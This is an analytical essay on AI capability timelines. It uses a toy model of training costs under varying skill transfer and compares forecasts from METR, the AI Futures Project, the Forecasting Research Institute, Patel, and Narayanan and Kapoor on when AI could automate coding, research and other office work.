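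METR's tracker still refers to this 2025 comparison for work outside software. AI has since improved a lot at software tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel says that computer use has improved much more slowly than programming. This seems to conflict with METR's similar doubling times for the two, but a field two years behind would look slow to most users even if it were improving just as fast.

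Horizons vary widely even among computer tasks. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* reports that the best systems at the time scored a little over 40% on OSWorld's simple tasks, while people score about 73% and typically need less than two minutes for each. It also notes that models could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% horizon of "years to decades" by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it forecasts something more like hours or days.

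### What it would cost to train everything

Suppose skills carry over only partly, and developers work through one task family after another. A toy model shows how much depends on transfer. Let the nth family cost

c × n^(−b),

where c is the cost of the first family and b is the strength of transfer. We can set c at $1 million, enough for 1,000 tasks at $1,000, a typical price for training tasks today. If b = 0, nothing carries over and every family costs $1 million. If b = 0.5, the 10,000th family costs $10,000. If b = 1, it costs $100, because each doubling of the number of families halves the price of the next one.

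| Number of families | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 billion | About $200 million | About $10 million |
| 10 million | $10 trillion | About $6.3 billion | About $17 million |

The number of families depends on how finely we divide up work. Ten families for each of a thousand occupations would make 10,000. If we count each laboratory's way of preparing slides separately, as in Patel's macrophage example, 10 million is more realistic.

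We can convert these costs into time by assuming that the industry spends $1 billion a year, about what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on training environments. With no transfer, 10,000 families take ten years and 10 million take 10,000 years. At b = 0.5, they take about ten weeks and six years. At b = 1, either number takes less than a week. Forecasters who differ only on b and the number of families can therefore disagree by thousands of years.

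The price of a task, c, matters less unless it changes drastically, because halving it only halves the total. But if AI systems learned to build the environments and c fell a thousandfold, 10 million families would cost $10 billion even without transfer.

None of the experiments on training environments measured b. The study by He and colleagues came closest. It found that the avoidable loss on unfamiliar software fell in proportion to the number of training worlds to the power −0.44. If the cost of finishing a model's training were proportional to the remaining loss, b would be 0.44, and 10 million families would cost about $15 billion, which a large AI company could afford. But all of those worlds were software, and b could easily be close to zero between software and nursing.

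### What the model leaves out

The toy model assumes that developers can buy training for any family at some price. They can't do this for work that nobody can check, or whose results take years to arrive, so they have to hope that training on short, checkable tasks carries over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a model trained on short inputs may get worse when users give it long ones. Patel sees this as a hint that the training may not carry over, but admits that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was explaining a problem with long inputs, which is much narrower than whether a model that can write programs could also run a business.

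A second omission is knowledge that exists only inside one firm, such as which complaints the telephone company's manager wants to see herself. A model could learn this on the job, and what it learned might help a little at the next company. A passage quoted by a reader in a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 less, perhaps following a power law. This is the same kind of curve as in the toy model, with firms in place of task families. But it describes only the knowledge that consultants have in common, so a model arriving from another firm would still have to learn the manager's preferences.

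Tasks also change, as the rules in Digital's expert system R1 did. If a tenth of 10 million families changed each year, and retraining on each cost as much as training on the last family did, retraining would cost about $316 million a year at b = 0.5 and $1 trillion a year at b = 0. Maintenance would therefore cost far more each year if transfer were weak.

Finally, the model leaves out everything after training, including connecting the trained AI to a company's software, checking its work and paying for its mistakes.

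### Current forecasts

Forecasters disagree about what has to happen before AI can do most work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most recent dates from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts begin with automated coding and AI research. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from a large panel of specialists and successful forecasters. Patel focuses on learning on the job, while Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, focus on how slowly organisations adopt new methods.

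| Forecaster | Edition | What has to happen | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% chance) |
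| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | The same |
| Patel | June 2026 | Models learn from the work they do for users | A sketch for the end of 2027 | New methods put the lessons into the weights |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Over decades | Firms and institutions adapt at their usual pace |

### Coding first, then everything else

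The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group added two ways to estimate the date without METR's horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, uses "uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI.

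For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026 (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date in the spring of 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest faster growth, but employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. All three methods gave similar dates.

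This calculation involves only software, so it doesn't depend on transfer to fields such as law, nursing or sales. Transfer becomes important at the next step, from automating AI research to automating other work. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They see a substantial chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before the end of the same year.

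Their main new evidence is a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, a speed-up of this size by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

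This is strong evidence that AI research got faster, though METR's uncertainty is large. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure for well-defined tasks could be from 1.3 to 3. METR also cautioned that the index measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, although the figure could understate future improvement if research is automated further. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

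For other white-collar work, the evidence is much less direct. A superhuman researcher could design a model that learns law quickly, or build the training data that present models lack, without knowing any law itself. The forecast therefore depends more on whether AI research can make legal skill easy to acquire than on whether programming skill carries over to law. In the toy model, the researcher would have to raise b or lower c.

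The AI Futures Project's August edition mentions a weakness in this step, which is that data implicitly improve in proportion to algorithms in its model. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the timelines "a bit", especially if developers can't fully rely on artificial data. That guess seems about right for coding, because a computer can check most of the results. It seems too small for work whose data exist only in hospitals and courtrooms, because an AI researcher in a data centre would have to wait as long as a human for the results.

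### The word "every"

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a more demanding event than most people mean by general AI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the chance before 2100 by the conditional chance for each earlier date gives about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, although this combines the medians of separate questions.

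If general AI must reach the standard in every occupation, its date depends on the slowest occupation, and transfer determines how far that one lags behind the others. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of reaching the standard in each of 500 occupations. If success in each occupation is independent of success in the others, the system's chance of reaching the standard in all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. If all the occupations depend on a single underlying skill, the chance is still 99%. A forecaster who believes in strong transfer can therefore accept this definition and still give an early date.

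The panel apparently doesn't expect transfer that strong. Its median expert expects a model to achieve 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and AGI by 2050. For superforecasters the dates are 2028 and 2047. Transfer doesn't explain the whole gap, since an eight-hour task is much shorter than most projects and the definition of AGI also limits the cost. But anyone who expected other office work to follow software within a few years would not leave a gap of two decades.

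The panel may have been too cautious about software. Its median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The survey took place six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Correcting the software forecast would bring the dates forward somewhat, but we would still not know how much of the 20-year gap to remove.

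### Learning on the job

Patel's forecast depends on learning on the job, and he doesn't think written notes can replace it. He compares giving a model notes to teaching the saxophone by having one complete beginner try it, write down what went wrong, and pass the notes to another.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a hypothetical model at the end of 2027 that works beside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the week went well, training puts the useful lessons into the shared weights. The model starts with checkable tasks and gradually learns others close to those it can already do. This also depends on transfer, but only from one task to the next. A model that can handle invoices might learn to handle late payments, and later to negotiate with suppliers, without anyone building a training environment for negotiation.

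But one thumbs up for a week's work gives very little information, and a customer may approve work containing a mistake she hasn't noticed. Patel's late-2027 picture is also more a sketch of how learning on the job might work than a forecast of when it will. Some people at Anthropic were more optimistic than Patel had been when he estimated five to ten years. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Amodei called continual learning "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In June 2026, Patel still considered the problem unsolved.

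If learning on the job works, the number of task families would no longer matter much, because ordinary users would supply the experience as they worked and developers wouldn't have to find and pay for each family. The toy model's cost of $10 trillion for 10 million families without transfer would be irrelevant, although each new job would still start with a period of training.

### Fast progress with weak transfer, slow adoption with strong transfer

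Weak transfer doesn't rule out fast progress. Even at b = 0, $1 billion buys training for 1,000 families, and developers will start with the valuable ones that a computer can check. If automating AI research takes 100 families, that costs $100 million, less than AI companies already spend on environments. So the AI Futures Project could be right about automated coders and AI researchers even if programming skill carried over to nothing else. Programming would then change radically, but a biologist with unusual slides would see hardly any change, at least until the automated researchers found a better way to learn.

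Strong transfer doesn't guarantee fast adoption either. Suppose that in 2028 a model can do any office job at the telephone company after reading a page of instructions. The company still has to give it access to customers' accounts, decide who is responsible when the model refunds the wrong person, and find out how often it makes such mistakes. If 10% of the companies without the model adopt it each year (an invented figure), it will take between six and seven years for half of all companies to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays like these to determine how fast the economy changes.

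A sufficiently general model could shorten some of the delays by connecting itself to the company's software and writing its own tests. But the company would still have to decide how many wrong refunds are acceptable, and a cautious manager might want to watch the model handle a full year of complaints first. Even if she agreed with the AI Futures Project about what the model can do in 2028, her customers might still be talking to a clerk in 2030.
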